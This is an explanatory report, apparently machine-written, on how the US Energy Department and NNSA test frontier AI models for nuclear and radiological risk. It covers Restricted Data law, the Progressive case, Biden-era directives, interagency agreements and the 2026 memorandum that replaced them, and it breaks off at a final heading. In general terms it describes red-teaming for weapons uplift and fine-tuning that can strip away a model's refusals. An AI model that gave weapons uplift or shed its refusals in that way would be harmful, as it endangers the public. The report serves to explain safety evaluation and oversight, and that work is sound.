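# How the US Department of Energy and NNSA test AI models for nuclear and radiological risk

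## Nuclear secrecy, the weapons laboratories and AI models

The US Department of Energy tests whether AI models could help someone build a nuclear weapon, or a device that spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. It does this mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the semi-autonomous part of the department that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. According to *AI*, the department's overview of its work in the field, the department leads this testing for the whole US government and coordinates with other agencies on chemical, biological and other threats. NNSA's testing of Anthropic's models became public in November 2024, when Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that it had been under way since that April.

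The work fell to an energy department because of laws and institutions that are decades older than the models.

### Frontier models, red-teaming and uplift

A frontier model, such as one of Anthropic's Claude models or OpenAI's GPT models, is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Developers train it on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public internet, and it can then answer questions on almost any subject, from tax law to reactor physics. Nobody has a list of all the information it can provide, so developers have to question it many times and in many ways to find out what its answers would give someone trying to build a bomb.

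In red-teaming, experts act as adversaries and try to get harmful help from the model. Somebody then has to judge whether its answers are correct, because a fluent, confident but wrong explanation of weapon physics may help nobody, and could even set back a person who believes it by a year.

The testers ultimately care about uplift, which is how much better a person can do a harmful task with the model than with other available sources. A model that recites an encyclopedia entry gives almost no uplift, however alarming the subject, because the person could already look it up, but a model that spots the mistake in someone's plan may give a lot. To tell these cases apart, a judge needs to know what is true, what is public, and which missing piece holds people up. A company can hire people who know all of that for most dangerous subjects, but not for nuclear weapons.

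### NNSA and the national laboratories

NNSA keeps the US nuclear stockpile safe, secure and reliable, and it works to stop weapons and weapon materials from spreading to other countries or terrorists. Wendin Smith, the official who spoke to Axios about the Anthropic tests, ran its counterterrorism and counterproliferation work.

Most of the science happens in the Energy Department's national laboratories, which contractors run for the government. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design the nuclear explosives, and Sandia engineers the non-nuclear parts of the weapons. Maintaining the stockpile takes extensive modelling and simulation, so the laboratories have some of the government's largest computers. They now use frontier models themselves. The Department of Energy's *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* describes commercial models running on Venado, a supercomputer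 that the laboratory operates as a classified system.

There is no private market in nuclear weapon design. Universities teach nuclear physics and reactor engineering, but physicists learn how a weapon works inside the weapons programme, from colleagues and from records that stay there. Smith told Axios that her agency's expertise was "uniquely situated" for evaluating AI models, and Marina Favaro, who led national security policy at Anthropic, said much the same of the federal government as a whole. Both had a partnership to promote, but the claim is hard to dispute because the law largely restricts weapon design information to the government and the people it clears.

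### Restricted Data

That law goes back to 1946. Congress took atomic energy away from the Army, which had run the wartime Manhattan Project, and gave it to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. Congress also kept the project's rigid controls on information and named the protected information Restricted Data, as Quist's *Security Classification of Information* (2002) recounts. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept this category. The Energy Department now has the authority to run it for the entire government, according to the introduction to its rule, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018).

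The definition is short. In the U.S. Code, the official collection of federal statutes, Restricted Data means "all data concerning" any of these:

- the "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons";
- making special nuclear material;
- using special nuclear material to produce energy.

The category excludes data that the government has declassified or otherwise removed from it. Special nuclear material is plutonium, uranium enriched in the isotopes 233 or 235, and any other material that the authorities add by formal determination. Control over these materials is the main limit on who can build a nuclear weapon. Natural uranium and thorium are classed separately, as source material. The Act defines an atomic weapon as a device that uses atomic energy and whose principal purpose is to serve as a weapon, a prototype or a test device. The definition excludes the missile or aircraft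 that carries the device, provided the two can be separated.

The definition applies regardless of who produced or owns the data, or whether anyone ever marked it secret. Taken literally, the third item would also cover much of what the civilian nuclear power industry knows. Declassification keeps the category workable. A later section of the U.S. Code requires the authorities to continually identify data that people can publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security", and to release it.

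The rule now in force, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), reflects decades of such decisions. Officials presume that information is unclassified if it concerns basic science, civilian power reactors and their fuel cycle (except enrichment technology), the general effects of nuclear weapons, or general descriptions of how countries produce nuclear materials. They presume that information is classified if it concerns detailed weapon designs, the vulnerabilities of US weapons, or details of the critical steps in producing nuclear materials. A single subject therefore often includes both public and secret information. For example, a general account of a process can be public while the details of one step in it are Restricted Data.

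### Information that is born secret

Most government secrets become secret when an official decides to classify them under an executive order, which covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. By contrast, information that meets the definition of Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it, and stays secret until the government declassifies it. Lawyers call this the "born secret" or "born classified" doctrine.

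Goodale (1979), in *'Born Classified'*, a column for the *New York Law Journal*, explained that under this theory the government need not prove in court that anyone had classified the information or that it had leaked from government files. The government need only show that the information meets the definition in the Act and that the publisher had the state of mind the Act requires. The doctrine has also shaped practice outside the courts. In the Nth Country Experiment, a government exercise in the 1960s, two scientists tried to work out a weapon design. They received clearances because anything they came up with would be legally secret as soon as they came up with it.

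The current rule is less strict than the slogan suggests, though it is not entirely clear. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, officials presume that new information fitting the definition is Restricted Data until the director of the department's Office of Classification rules on it. The director must consider, among other things, whether the information would help an adversary or a terrorist, whether it is already too widely known for classification to be credible, and whether publishing it would benefit the public. If significant doubt remains, the director must not classify it.

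Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can designate information as Restricted Data if private people generated it without a government contract, and they must do so in writing. The department must then announce the decision in the Federal Register, though it need not give details.

These provisions are hard to reconcile. If a physicist works out something about weapon design at home, her work is already presumptive Restricted Data under the first provision, but under the second nothing she has written is classified until one of the department's two most senior officials signs a document. The problem would be harder if an AI model produced the same text, because it is not obvious who generated it.

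### United States v. Progressive

The best-known test of the doctrine came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article for the magazine *The Progressive* on how a hydrogen bomb works. In late February the magazine sent a copy to the Energy Department and asked it to check the technical accuracy. According to Judge Robert Warren's opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), department officials concluded that a significant portion of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts, but the magazine refused. The government sued on 8 March, and the next day Warren temporarily barred publication.

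The defendants argued that any diligent person could find everything in the article in public sources, and that other nations had the information or could get it. The government conceded that some of it was public, but argued that public facts can become classifiable when someone combines them, if the combination would do serious harm. It also had an affidavit from the physicist Hans Bethe, who did not believe that scientists outside the weapons programmes knew the central concepts.

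Warren sided with the government on the facts. He found concepts in the article that he could not find in the public record. He also thought that even the public parts had taken skill, since Morland had needed to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones and to ask the right questions or guess well. He thought the article might help a medium-size country develop a hydrogen bomb faster, as a "ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, because building the bomb takes a large industrial base and a team of capable scientists.

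This is an argument about uplift, made 45 years before NNSA began testing Claude. Warren was comparing what a reader could do with the article to what the same reader could do without it, and he had states in mind rather than individuals. His remarks on assembly also apply fairly directly to AI. Language models are good at picking the relevant facts out of scattered material and putting them in order, and under the government's 1979 theory the result could be secret even if each fact was public.

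Warren held that the Act applied to publishing in a magazine and that its provisions were neither vague nor overbroad. To his knowledge, no American court had ever restrained a publication in this way. He wrote that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe First Amendment rights, but that a mistaken ruling in its favor might contribute to nuclear war. He decided against the magazine because the second mistake would be worse. He first offered the two sides mediation by a panel of five. When that failed, he issued a preliminary injunction, an order that keeps things as they are until a full trial.

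The case never went to trial. Other newspapers published the information, the government dropped its effort to block publication, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November 1979, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)* recounts. The courts dismissed the case as moot. To get the injunction from Warren, the government had to show only that it was reasonably likely to win, so his findings are one trial judge's provisional view. No higher court has decided whether Congress can make an idea secret at birth.

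Under the current rule, an unauthorised release does not by itself declassify information. A passage on a public website, where an AI developer's software may collect it as training text, can therefore still be Restricted Data.

### Who may see it

A person needs a security clearance and a "need to know" to see Restricted Data. The Energy Department's Q clearance covers material at the Top Secret and Secret levels, while the lesser L clearance covers Restricted Data only at the lowest level, Confidential. Officials assign the levels by how much damage a disclosure would do, and for Top Secret that is "exceptionally grave damage" to national security. Need to know is a separate test, so a cleared engineer who works on one component has no right to read about the others.

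The Code of Federal Regulations also forbids people with security clearances to confirm that information in the open literature is classified, or even that it is accurate, if they suspect it is Restricted Data. The reasoning is that an expert's confirmation would make a rumour more damaging.

Biology and chemistry have no equivalent. The government holds secrets in both fields, but an official has to classify them, and they do not extend to what a university or company discovers for itself. The rule that protects weapon designs lists chemistry, biology and medicine among the subjects that officials presume to be unclassified. Most of what a tester would need to judge a model's answer about a pathogen or toxic chemical is in journals and textbooks, and an AI company can hire a virologist who is free to grade the answers and explain the grades.

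In the *Progressive* case, the Federation of American Scientists, whose members included half of America's Nobel laureates, warned the court that recombinant DNA research might one day reveal means of destruction that should not be published. Congress has not extended the born-secret rule to biology, however. In the same period, the National Security Agency wanted some control over academic work on cryptography but settled for a voluntary scheme, which lasted about a decade, in which researchers submitted papers for review.

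### What a company cannot check

An AI company checking whether its model gives dangerous nuclear answers therefore cannot lawfully receive the information that would tell its staff which answers are right, unless those staff have clearances and a need to know. Anthropic calls the evaluation of nuclear risks "challenging for a private company acting alone".

Hiring retired weapons designers does not solve the problem, because they are still bound to secrecy. A designer who corrected a model's mistake for an uncleared colleague could well be disclosing Restricted Data. Getting security clearances for some of the company's own employees helps more. The department's rules allow contractors to have access to Restricted Data, and cleared employees could review the results in an approved facility, but they could not share what they learned with the colleagues who train the model and decide on its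 release.

The government has the nuclear knowledge, but companies own the models and choose their training data, safeguards and release dates. Los Alamos can run frontier models on a classified machine because their developers cooperated. When Anthropic worked with NNSA, it had to protect its users' data while NNSA protected classified information, and Anthropic describes working around both restrictions as harder than the technical work. President Biden told the Energy Department to bring the classified knowledge and the models together in an executive order of October 2023 and a national security memorandum of October 2024.

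## The tasks set by the 2023 order and the 2024 memorandum

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), signed by President Biden on 30 October 2023, covers a wide range of federal action on AI, including consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Only a few of its clauses concern nuclear risk. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which the order called for, is dated 24 October 2024 and is far more specific about nuclear testing. It names NNSA, describes what NNSA should build, and sets dates. It also has a classified annex, so NNSA may have instructions that the public cannot read.

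President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but by then its deadlines for the Energy Department's testing tools had passed.

### Tools, testbeds and guardrails

Section 4.1 of the order deals with standards for AI safety. Most of it concerns the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, which had to write guidelines for developers on safe development and red-teaming. Section 4.1(b) gave the Energy Secretary 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to draw up a plan for the department's own AI evaluation tools and testbeds, and to carry it out as far as the law and her budget allowed. The order defines a testbed as a facility or mechanism equipped for "rigorous, transparent, and replicable testing". The word "transparent" is hard to reconcile with tests that only people with clearances can see.

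At a minimum, the tools had to evaluate whether a model could produce outputs that may represent threats or hazards in these areas:

- nuclear;
- nonproliferation;
- biological;
- chemical;
- critical infrastructure;
- energy security.

The paragraph does not explain how a nuclear threat differs from a nonproliferation threat. The list omits radiological threats, although the order mentions them elsewhere. Since the list is a minimum, the department could add them.

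The Secretary had to use existing solutions where possible and consult AI companies, academics, civil society and outside evaluators. The tools also had to assess "near-term extrapolations" of what AI systems can do, so tests had to remain useful for the generation of models after those of 2023. For a test of nuclear risk, this probably means including problems that no current model can solve, so that testers notice when a later model does.

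Section 4.1(b) also required guardrails, meaning safeguards that reduce the risks the tools measure. The department therefore had to help make models safer as well as assess them, even though it owned none of the commercial ones.

The Secretary could do all this "solely for the purposes of guarding against these threats". This limit matters more for the Energy Department than for most agencies because the department designs nuclear weapons. A tool that measures how much a model knows about weapon design could also interest someone who wanted the model's help designing a weapon. The concern is slightly different in chemistry and biology, because the United States has given up those weapons and other countries could suspect it of cheating. The 2024 memorandum therefore asks for safeguards so that nobody mistakes evaluations in these fields for work on offensive capabilities.

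### Homeland Security's study and the companies' reports

Section 4.4 of the order dealt with weapons of mass destruction more broadly and gave the lead to the Secretary of Homeland Security. He had 180 days, until 27 April 2024, to evaluate how people might misuse AI to develop or produce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, and how AI might help counter them. He had to consult the Energy Secretary and the White House science office, and draw on experts from the Energy Department, AI companies, universities and outside evaluators. His report to the President had to assess which types of model might present CBRN risks and recommend how to regulate or oversee their training, release and use.

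The Department of Energy's *Innovation, Safety, and Security* (2023), a blog post from the day after the signing, reverses these roles, with the Energy Department and the science office evaluating the threats and Homeland Security advising. The order's text governs, so the Energy Department advised on this study and led only on the tools in section 4.1(b).

Section 4.4 opens by stating a "particular focus on biological weapons". It then covers a National Academies study of AI and biosecurity and has several pages on the screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, but it includes no separate study of nuclear weapons.

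The order's rules for companies also list biology first. Under section 4.2(a), the Commerce Secretary had to require developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans, security measures and red-team results. Until NIST issued guidance on which tests counted, section 4.2(a)(i)(C) required companies to report any red-teaming they had done on four subjects: lowering the barrier to biological weapons for people outside governments, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

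Nuclear weapons are not on that list, which is odd because the order's definition of the models in question includes those that could substantially help non-experts to design, acquire or use CBRN weapons. A model's nuclear abilities could therefore help bring it under the reporting rule, but the company did not have to report the results of its tests of those abilities in the interim.

The order gives no reason for the omission. The drafters may have worried more about biology, or they may have seen little value in nuclear results from companies that could not lawfully know the right answers. In any case, the interim rule only required companies to disclose tests they had chosen to run, so adding nuclear weapons to the list would not have made anyone test for them.

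### What the department had done by October 2024

On 26 July 2024, the day of the deadline, the White House announced in its fact sheet *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) that agencies had completed every 270-day action on schedule. It credited the Energy Department with expanding its testbeds and model evaluation tools, and with using its facilities to evaluate the safety and security of models.

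According to Axios' *Biden administration hits AI executive order deadlines* (2024), the department had expanded its testbeds for "AI hardware and software, including privacy technologies", which sounds more like computing research than weapons assessment. Axios also said agencies had a political reason to hurry, because a Trump administration would find it harder to repeal an order whose tasks were mostly complete.

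Three months later, on the order's first anniversary, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) stated that the department had already used its tools "to test models' risk to nuclear security". The administration was assessing its own work a few days before an election, and the fact sheet gave no model, method or result. Still, the claim fits what Axios learned about NNSA's tests of Claude, which began in April 2024. It is therefore reasonable to believe that some nuclear testing took place before the July deadline, though it is much harder to tell whether the tools were any good.

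### Why AISI does not test for nuclear risk

By the time of the memorandum, the Commerce Department had its own testing body, the AI Safety Institute (AISI) at NIST. Section 3.3(c) of the memorandum made AISI the government's main point of contact with AI companies for voluntary testing before and after they release a model. Commerce also had to build a lasting ability to lead unclassified safety tests of frontier models before release, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, models acting autonomously and any other suitable risks. The memorandum made one exception, assigning the lead on nuclear risk to the Energy Department.

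The memorandum does not explain the exception, but the reason is fairly clear from the rest of the paragraph. AISI was to do unclassified testing, while agencies with special expertise would do classified testing in their own fields. Uncleared testers can grade most answers about biology but not answers about weapon design. AISI would therefore have needed cleared weapons specialists and a secure place for them to work, both of which the Energy Department already had.

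The exception also covers unclassified work. AISI leads unclassified assessments of biological and chemical risk, but the Energy Department leads all nuclear assessments, including tests that use only public information. The exception applies to AISI's advice to companies too. The memorandum gave AISI 180 days to issue guidance on measuring dangerous capabilities. This guidance had to cover biological and chemical weapons and automated cyber attacks, but not nuclear weapons. A developer could therefore pass all of AISI's tests and follow all of its guidance without learning anything about its model's nuclear risk.

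The division of work is less clear for radiological risk. The exception in section 3.3(c) mentions only "nuclear risk", and a device that spreads radioactive material involves no nuclear explosion. On a strict reading, AISI could have run unclassified radiological tests under the heading of other risks. However, section 3.3(f) assigns NNSA to test for both nuclear and radiological risks, and the Energy and Commerce Departments had already agreed that Energy would lead on both.

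### What NNSA had to build

Section 3.3(f)(iii) states that within 120 days the Energy Department "shall seek to develop the capability to perform rapid systematic testing" of models' capacity to "generate or exacerbate nuclear and radiological risks". The department must act primarily through NNSA and in close coordination with AISI and the National Security Agency (NSA).

The memorandum says NNSA shall "seek to" develop its testing capability within 120 days. The preceding paragraph gives NSA the same time to prepare classified tests of models' ability to aid cyber attacks, but says the agency "shall develop the capability". NNSA could therefore comply by making a serious attempt, while NSA had to have something working by the deadline. The memorandum does not explain the difference. One possible reason is that NNSA had to get companies' models onto computers that could also hold weapons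 secrets, though NSA faced a version of that problem too. The next day, the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) omitted the qualification and described the task as leading the testing and evaluation of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk.

Under the memorandum, NNSA also needed infrastructure for both classified and unclassified tests, and the tests could use Restricted Data and classified information about threats. Testers can check a model's answers against Restricted Data and use the threat information to decide what to ask. Knowing what real groups or governments have tried, and where they got stuck, can help testers avoid questions that are frightening but irrelevant.

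NNSA also had to create automated evaluations and update them regularly. In an automated evaluation, software gives the model a prepared set of problems and scores its answers, so the laboratories can easily repeat the same test on each new model. The problems need updating because once strong models have mastered them, the scores no longer show which model is more dangerous. An expert can also find things that prepared problems miss, by pressing the model on the wrong part of a half-right answer or approaching the subject from another direction. The memorandum therefore also asked for an interface through which people could red-team the models themselves.

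The memorandum also called for "technical and legal tooling" to transfer the government's own models, open-weight models and proprietary models to the facilities rapidly and securely. The developer of an open-weight model has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so NNSA can download it like anyone else. A proprietary model's weights are usually among its developer's most valuable secrets. NNSA can get them only through an agreement that satisfies both the company and the security officers, which is presumably why the memorandum mentions legal tooling.

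### The first evaluation and the report to the President

The Energy Department then had to use this capability to complete a first round of evaluations within 180 days of the memorandum. These had to cover what a frontier model knows about nuclear and radiological matters, what it can do, and what that implies. The memorandum required evaluations of only one model, to be finished within 30 days of the model becoming available to NNSA "at an appropriate classification level".

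The 30 days begin only when NNSA receives the model, so a company can publish its model first and share it with NNSA months later, or never. The limit requires NNSA to work quickly but does not require the company to share its model or delay a release. It is still useful, because a result has little value if it arrives after the developer has replaced the model.

The department had to test models "without significant modifications" and, as appropriate, with changes that could improve their performance, such as fine-tuning. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, can make a model better at a specialised task but can also make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests. The unmodified test shows roughly what an ordinary user could get from a model, while the modified test shows what a more capable adversary might get, such as a government that has stolen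 the model's weights or a group able to retrain an open-weight model. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights would need both results, because the model could be harmless in the first test and worrying in the second.

The department sends its assessments to the President through the national security adviser. The first was due within 270 days, with others to follow at least once a year. Each must summarise every nuclear and radiological evaluation from the previous 12 months, recommend whether corrective action is needed, and state whether the scientific tools and methods behind the evaluations were adequate. The last requirement is sensible because a test that finds no danger may simply be weak, and the President could not tell without some account of the method.

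The recommendation on corrective action must cover fixing any problems the tests reveal, as well as steps to safeguard Restricted Data and prevent its unauthorised disclosure under the Atomic Energy Act. A commercial model that produced such data would therefore raise a legal question as well as a safety one, even if the person asking had no use for the answer. The memorandum does not settle what the government could make the company do in that case.

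### The deadlines and what is known about them

The table counts forward from the dates of the two documents.

| Task | Lead | Source | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report to the President on CBRN misuse of AI | Homeland Security | 2023 order, 4.4 | 27 April 2024 |
| Plan for evaluation tools and testbeds | Energy Department | 2023 order, 4.1(b) | 26 July 2024 |
| Capability for nuclear and radiological testing | Energy Department, mainly through NNSA | 2024 memorandum, 3.3(f)(iii) | 21 February 2025 |
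| Initial evaluations of a frontier model | Energy Department | 2024 memorandum, 3.3(f)(iii)(A) | 22 April 2025 |
| First annual assessment to the President | Energy Department | 2024 memorandum, 3.3(f)(iii)(B) | 21 July 2025 |

All of the memorandum's dates for nuclear testing of AI models fell after Biden left office, the first a month later. McKenzie (2024), in *Biden Sets Priorities for Applications of AI to National Security*, wrote the day after the memorandum appeared that this timing left much of the work to the next administration's discretion. Liang (2024), in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*, an article for *Arms Control Today*, added that the Republican platform already promised to revoke the 2023 order. Liang thought that parts of Biden's system might still survive, because AISI had support in both parties and bills to establish it in law had passed committees in the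 House and Senate.

There is indirect evidence of progress toward the February deadline. NNSA had already been testing Claude for about ten months by then. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE*, an undated web page, describes teams red-teaming AI models at the national laboratories, joint work with other agencies on risks that include weapons of mass destruction, and computers for every category of information up to classified. The page still uses the name AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Secretary changed in June 2025, so the department probably wrote it before then. It does not mention automated nuclear evaluations or an interface for red-teamers, so it does not show whether NNSA had built what the memorandum described. Because the memorandum used the words "seek to", NNSA could have complied even if the system was unfinished at the deadline.

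NNSA could probably also meet the April deadline, since it had to evaluate only one frontier model and a company was already cooperating. But its work on Claude in 2024 does not prove that it evaluated a model with the new capability by 22 April 2025, or that it finished within 30 days of getting access. The testbeds page doesn't list a model or a date.

The July deadline is the hardest to check from outside. The assessment goes to the President and may well contain classified findings, and the memorandum does not require the department to publish a version of it. The memorandum's status under the new administration also affects whether officials still considered the date binding.

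### Who receives NNSA's results

The memorandum left nuclear testing to the Energy Department, but section 3.3(f)(i) required every agency that conducted or funded AI safety tests to share the results with AISI within 30 days of finishing them, subject to the rules that protect classified information. AISI also had to send the President an annual report covering the tests it had carried out and those others had shared with it.

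AISI was also the main channel for telling a developer that an agency had concluded its model's capabilities could significantly harm public safety. If NNSA found that a model could help someone past a real obstacle in building a weapon, it would have to tell AISI, which would then tell the company, each sharing as much detail as the recipients were cleared to receive. The company's engineers might get little more than a warning and some advice about safeguards. The arrangement spares companies from dealing with half a dozen agencies, but in the nuclear case it puts AISI between the NNSA experts who understand the finding and the developers who can act on it.

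The memorandum requires close coordination between NNSA and NSA but doesn't give NSA a specific nuclear task. Both agencies had to prepare classified tests by 21 February 2025. They would have faced some of the same practical problems, such as moving a company's model onto a secure machine, and it would have made sense to share solutions.

Homeland Security led the CBRN study in 2023 but has no role in the memorandum's paragraph on nuclear testing. Under section 3.3(f), it is to continue applying AISI's guidance to critical infrastructure through its cybersecurity agency. It has a larger role in section 3.3(g), on chemical and biological risks, where it supplies expertise and information about threats.

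That section also shows that nuclear testing was much further along than chemical and biological testing. The Energy Department, Homeland Security and AISI had 210 days, until 22 May 2025, to write a roadmap for classified chemical and biological testing, and the Energy Department had 270 days to set up a pilot project. Under the memorandum, NNSA was supposed to have evaluated a frontier model a month before the roadmap was due.

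### The agreement between Energy and Commerce

The Department of Energy and the Department of Commerce had settled much of this in their *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) before Biden signed his memorandum. Energy signed the agreement on 22 July and Commerce on 22 August, according to *Energy and Commerce Departments Sign Pact to Evaluate AI Safety* (2024), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis. Jill Hruby, then head of NNSA, was one of the signatories. The departments did not announce the agreement until 30 October, six days after Biden's memorandum.

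Under the agreement, the Energy Department intends to lead both classified and unclassified evaluations of AI models for radiological and nuclear threats, before and after release. It also performs chemical and biological evaluations, though the agreement does not say it will lead them. Commerce intends to lead unclassified evaluations for many other dangers, including chemical, biological and cyber threats and loss of control over AI systems. Morgan Lewis' summary omits the word "unclassified" when describing Commerce's evaluations, which makes Commerce's share look larger than it is.

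Commerce also negotiates with AI companies for access to their models on behalf of both departments. The outcome could greatly affect nuclear testing, since NNSA's 30 days begin only when it has a model. If Commerce secures access for unclassified testing over the internet but not a copy that NNSA can run on a classified computer, part of the nuclear work cannot start. However, the agreement does not stop either department from working with other organisations, so NNSA could still deal directly with companies, as it had with Anthropic.

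The clauses on secrecy let Energy brief Commerce staff about classified outcomes and conclusions, and about classified testbeds in its cloud computing systems, if the staff have clearances and a need to know. Energy can also share red-teaming techniques and results "as appropriate". A few cleared people at AISI could therefore understand a nuclear finding that the institute as a whole could not see.

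The agreement is a statement of intent and is not legally binding. It commits no money or staff, and either department can leave with 30 days' notice. It expires after five years, in August 2029, unless the departments renew it.

The Department of Energy's *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) puts little emphasis on the nuclear part of the agreement. It lists the key areas as classified evaluations of chemical and biological risks and technologies for protecting private data. Perhaps the nuclear role received less emphasis because nobody disputed it. The two departments overlap in chemical and biological testing, where Commerce leads the unclassified work and Energy supplies the secure facilities.

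### The TRAINS taskforce

In November 2024 AISI brought the agencies together in the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (20 November 2024), the group would carry out the memorandum's plan for a whole-of-government approach. The founding members were the Defense Department, including NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024) announced in December 2024 that it was one of the ten.

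The members planned to develop new evaluation methods and benchmarks together, and to run joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. The subjects NIST lists include radiological and nuclear security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

AISI chairs the taskforce, so it now coordinates a group that works on nuclear assessments, although the memorandum excluded it from leading them. These roles can be compatible. A chair can arrange for laboratories to share a method for comparing models, or for several agencies to test a new model at the same time, while NNSA keeps control of the nuclear questions and answers. Coordination is also useful because the weaknesses that let a user past a model's safeguards often have little to do with the subject of the request. If biological testers find a way to get a model to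 stop refusing, nuclear testers need to know about it.

The TRAINS taskforce outlasted the administration that created it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established AISI as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. According to NIST's page, updated in May 2026, TRAINS has continued to expand under CAISI and now includes participants from more than ten agencies. This is better evidence of continuity than the memorandum's deadlines, but the page does not describe any test for nuclear risk that the taskforce has carried out.

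### The department's other AI testing

Most of the Energy Department's AI testbeds have nothing to do with weapons. The department's testbeds page describes dedicated AI testbeds at seven national laboratories, ranging from single processors to systems with hundreds of linked computers. Much of their work is on unusual chips, energy efficiency and privacy technology, so a new AI testbed does not necessarily address nuclear risk.

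The Mjölnir AI Testbed, for example, tests models that help to run or plan energy systems. The department's office for cybersecurity, energy security and emergency response launched it in April 2026 with Lawrence Livermore, and it is easy to confuse with NNSA's work because Lawrence Livermore is one of the weapons laboratories. The Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) describes it as a service for electric utilities, grid operators, technology vendors and researchers. They upload a model, and the platform attacks it to see whether it will behave unsafely, leak sensitive data or keep working when something fails. Users can then compare models and choose the sturdier one. FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* likewise presents it as a way for the energy sector to find weaknesses in its models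 before relying on them.

Mjölnir deals with attacks on models, such as using manipulated data to mislead the software a utility uses to forecast electricity demand. NNSA's tests examine what someone could learn about weapons from a model. A model might do very well on one kind of test and badly on the other, because its resistance to manipulated data does not indicate what weapons information it contains.

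The division became slightly less clear in July 2026, when the same office and laboratory released Stormbreaker, which extends Mjölnir to language models and AI agents (systems that can take actions with software tools). The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that users can change one part of a set-up at a time, such as the instructions or the tools, and measure the effect. They can also make a task steadily harder until the model fails. Operators can use Stormbreaker to study how well AI would help both attackers and defenders. That includes misuse, but the target is a power system and its control equipment.

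Section 4.1(b) of the 2023 order listed threats to critical infrastructure and energy security alongside nuclear threats, and a single set of departmental tools could have covered them all. The work has since gone to different offices. The department presents Mjölnir as part of President Trump's Genesis Mission, a national programme to speed up scientific discovery with AI. NIST has also joined the programme through a separate agreement with the Energy Department's Office of Science.

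## Voluntary testing and the department's legal authority

An order directing an agency to develop the ability to test AI models does not require companies to submit them. Even a company that must submit its model may be free to release it regardless of the results, unless an official has the power to block the release. President Biden's order and memorandum gave the Energy Department many duties, but no power to demand a model or block its release. President Trump has since rescinded both documents, and the public texts he signed in their place do not grant the department those powers either. Based on the public record, a developer can decline to have NNSA test its model.

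### What the revocation changed

Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025. This ended the main duty Biden had placed on companies, which was to report to the Commerce Department. The change hardly affected nuclear testing, which the interim rule had not covered. The Energy Secretary's duty to build evaluation tools also ended, but the revocation did not require the department to dismantle any testbeds it had already built.

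Soon afterwards Trump signed another order. According to *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026), it directed senior officials to end all the measures Biden had adopted to regulate advanced AI models. The 2024 memorandum nevertheless remained in force for another 16 months, perhaps because it mostly instructed agencies rather than companies. NNSA's deadlines of February, April and July 2025 therefore still formally applied, though it is much less clear that anyone in the White House was waiting for the results.

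### The memorandum that replaced Biden's

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on AI. Section 3(f) "rescinds and replaces" the 2024 memorandum and its accompanying guidance. The new text contains no instruction to test models for nuclear or radiological risk. The government's public instructions no longer include the rapid testing capability, the 30-day limit on a first evaluation or the annual assessment for the President.

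NSPM-11 is mainly about getting the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI quickly. Most of the testing it calls for would show whether a model is reliable, secure and controllable enough for the government to depend on. Section 5(f), for example, requires the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence to propose standard test methods, and gives the Energy Department no named role. A model could pass these tests and still give someone substantial help with building a bomb.

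NSPM-11 does require the Energy Secretary to help plan secure computing facilities, including a "test range" for national security uses of AI, and to share data and models with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Section 4(c) comes closest to NNSA's old task. It gave the Energy Department, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies until 3 October 2026 to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". These partnerships may include joint red-team exercises, but their stated purpose is to protect American AI technology, for instance from rivals who copy a model by training their own on its answers. NNSA could bring nuclear questions to such an exercise if the company agreed to take part, but section 4(c) doesn't require NNSA to do so.

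NSPM-11 also calls for a classified annex by 3 September 2026. Testing AI models for nuclear risk would be a natural subject for the annex, so NNSA may still have a classified version of the task it no longer has publicly.

NNSA probably doesn't need an instruction to test a model if the developer agrees. It began testing Claude six months before Biden's memorandum gave it that job, and section 7 of Trump's memorandum preserves each department's existing legal authority. The agreement between the Energy and Commerce Departments also predates Biden's memorandum, so the rescission probably did not end it. It is therefore the clearest public basis for the Energy Department's lead on nuclear evaluations, although it is only a statement of intent. After the rescission, however, NNSA could cut back or stop its testing without violating any public instruction.

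### Executive Order 14409

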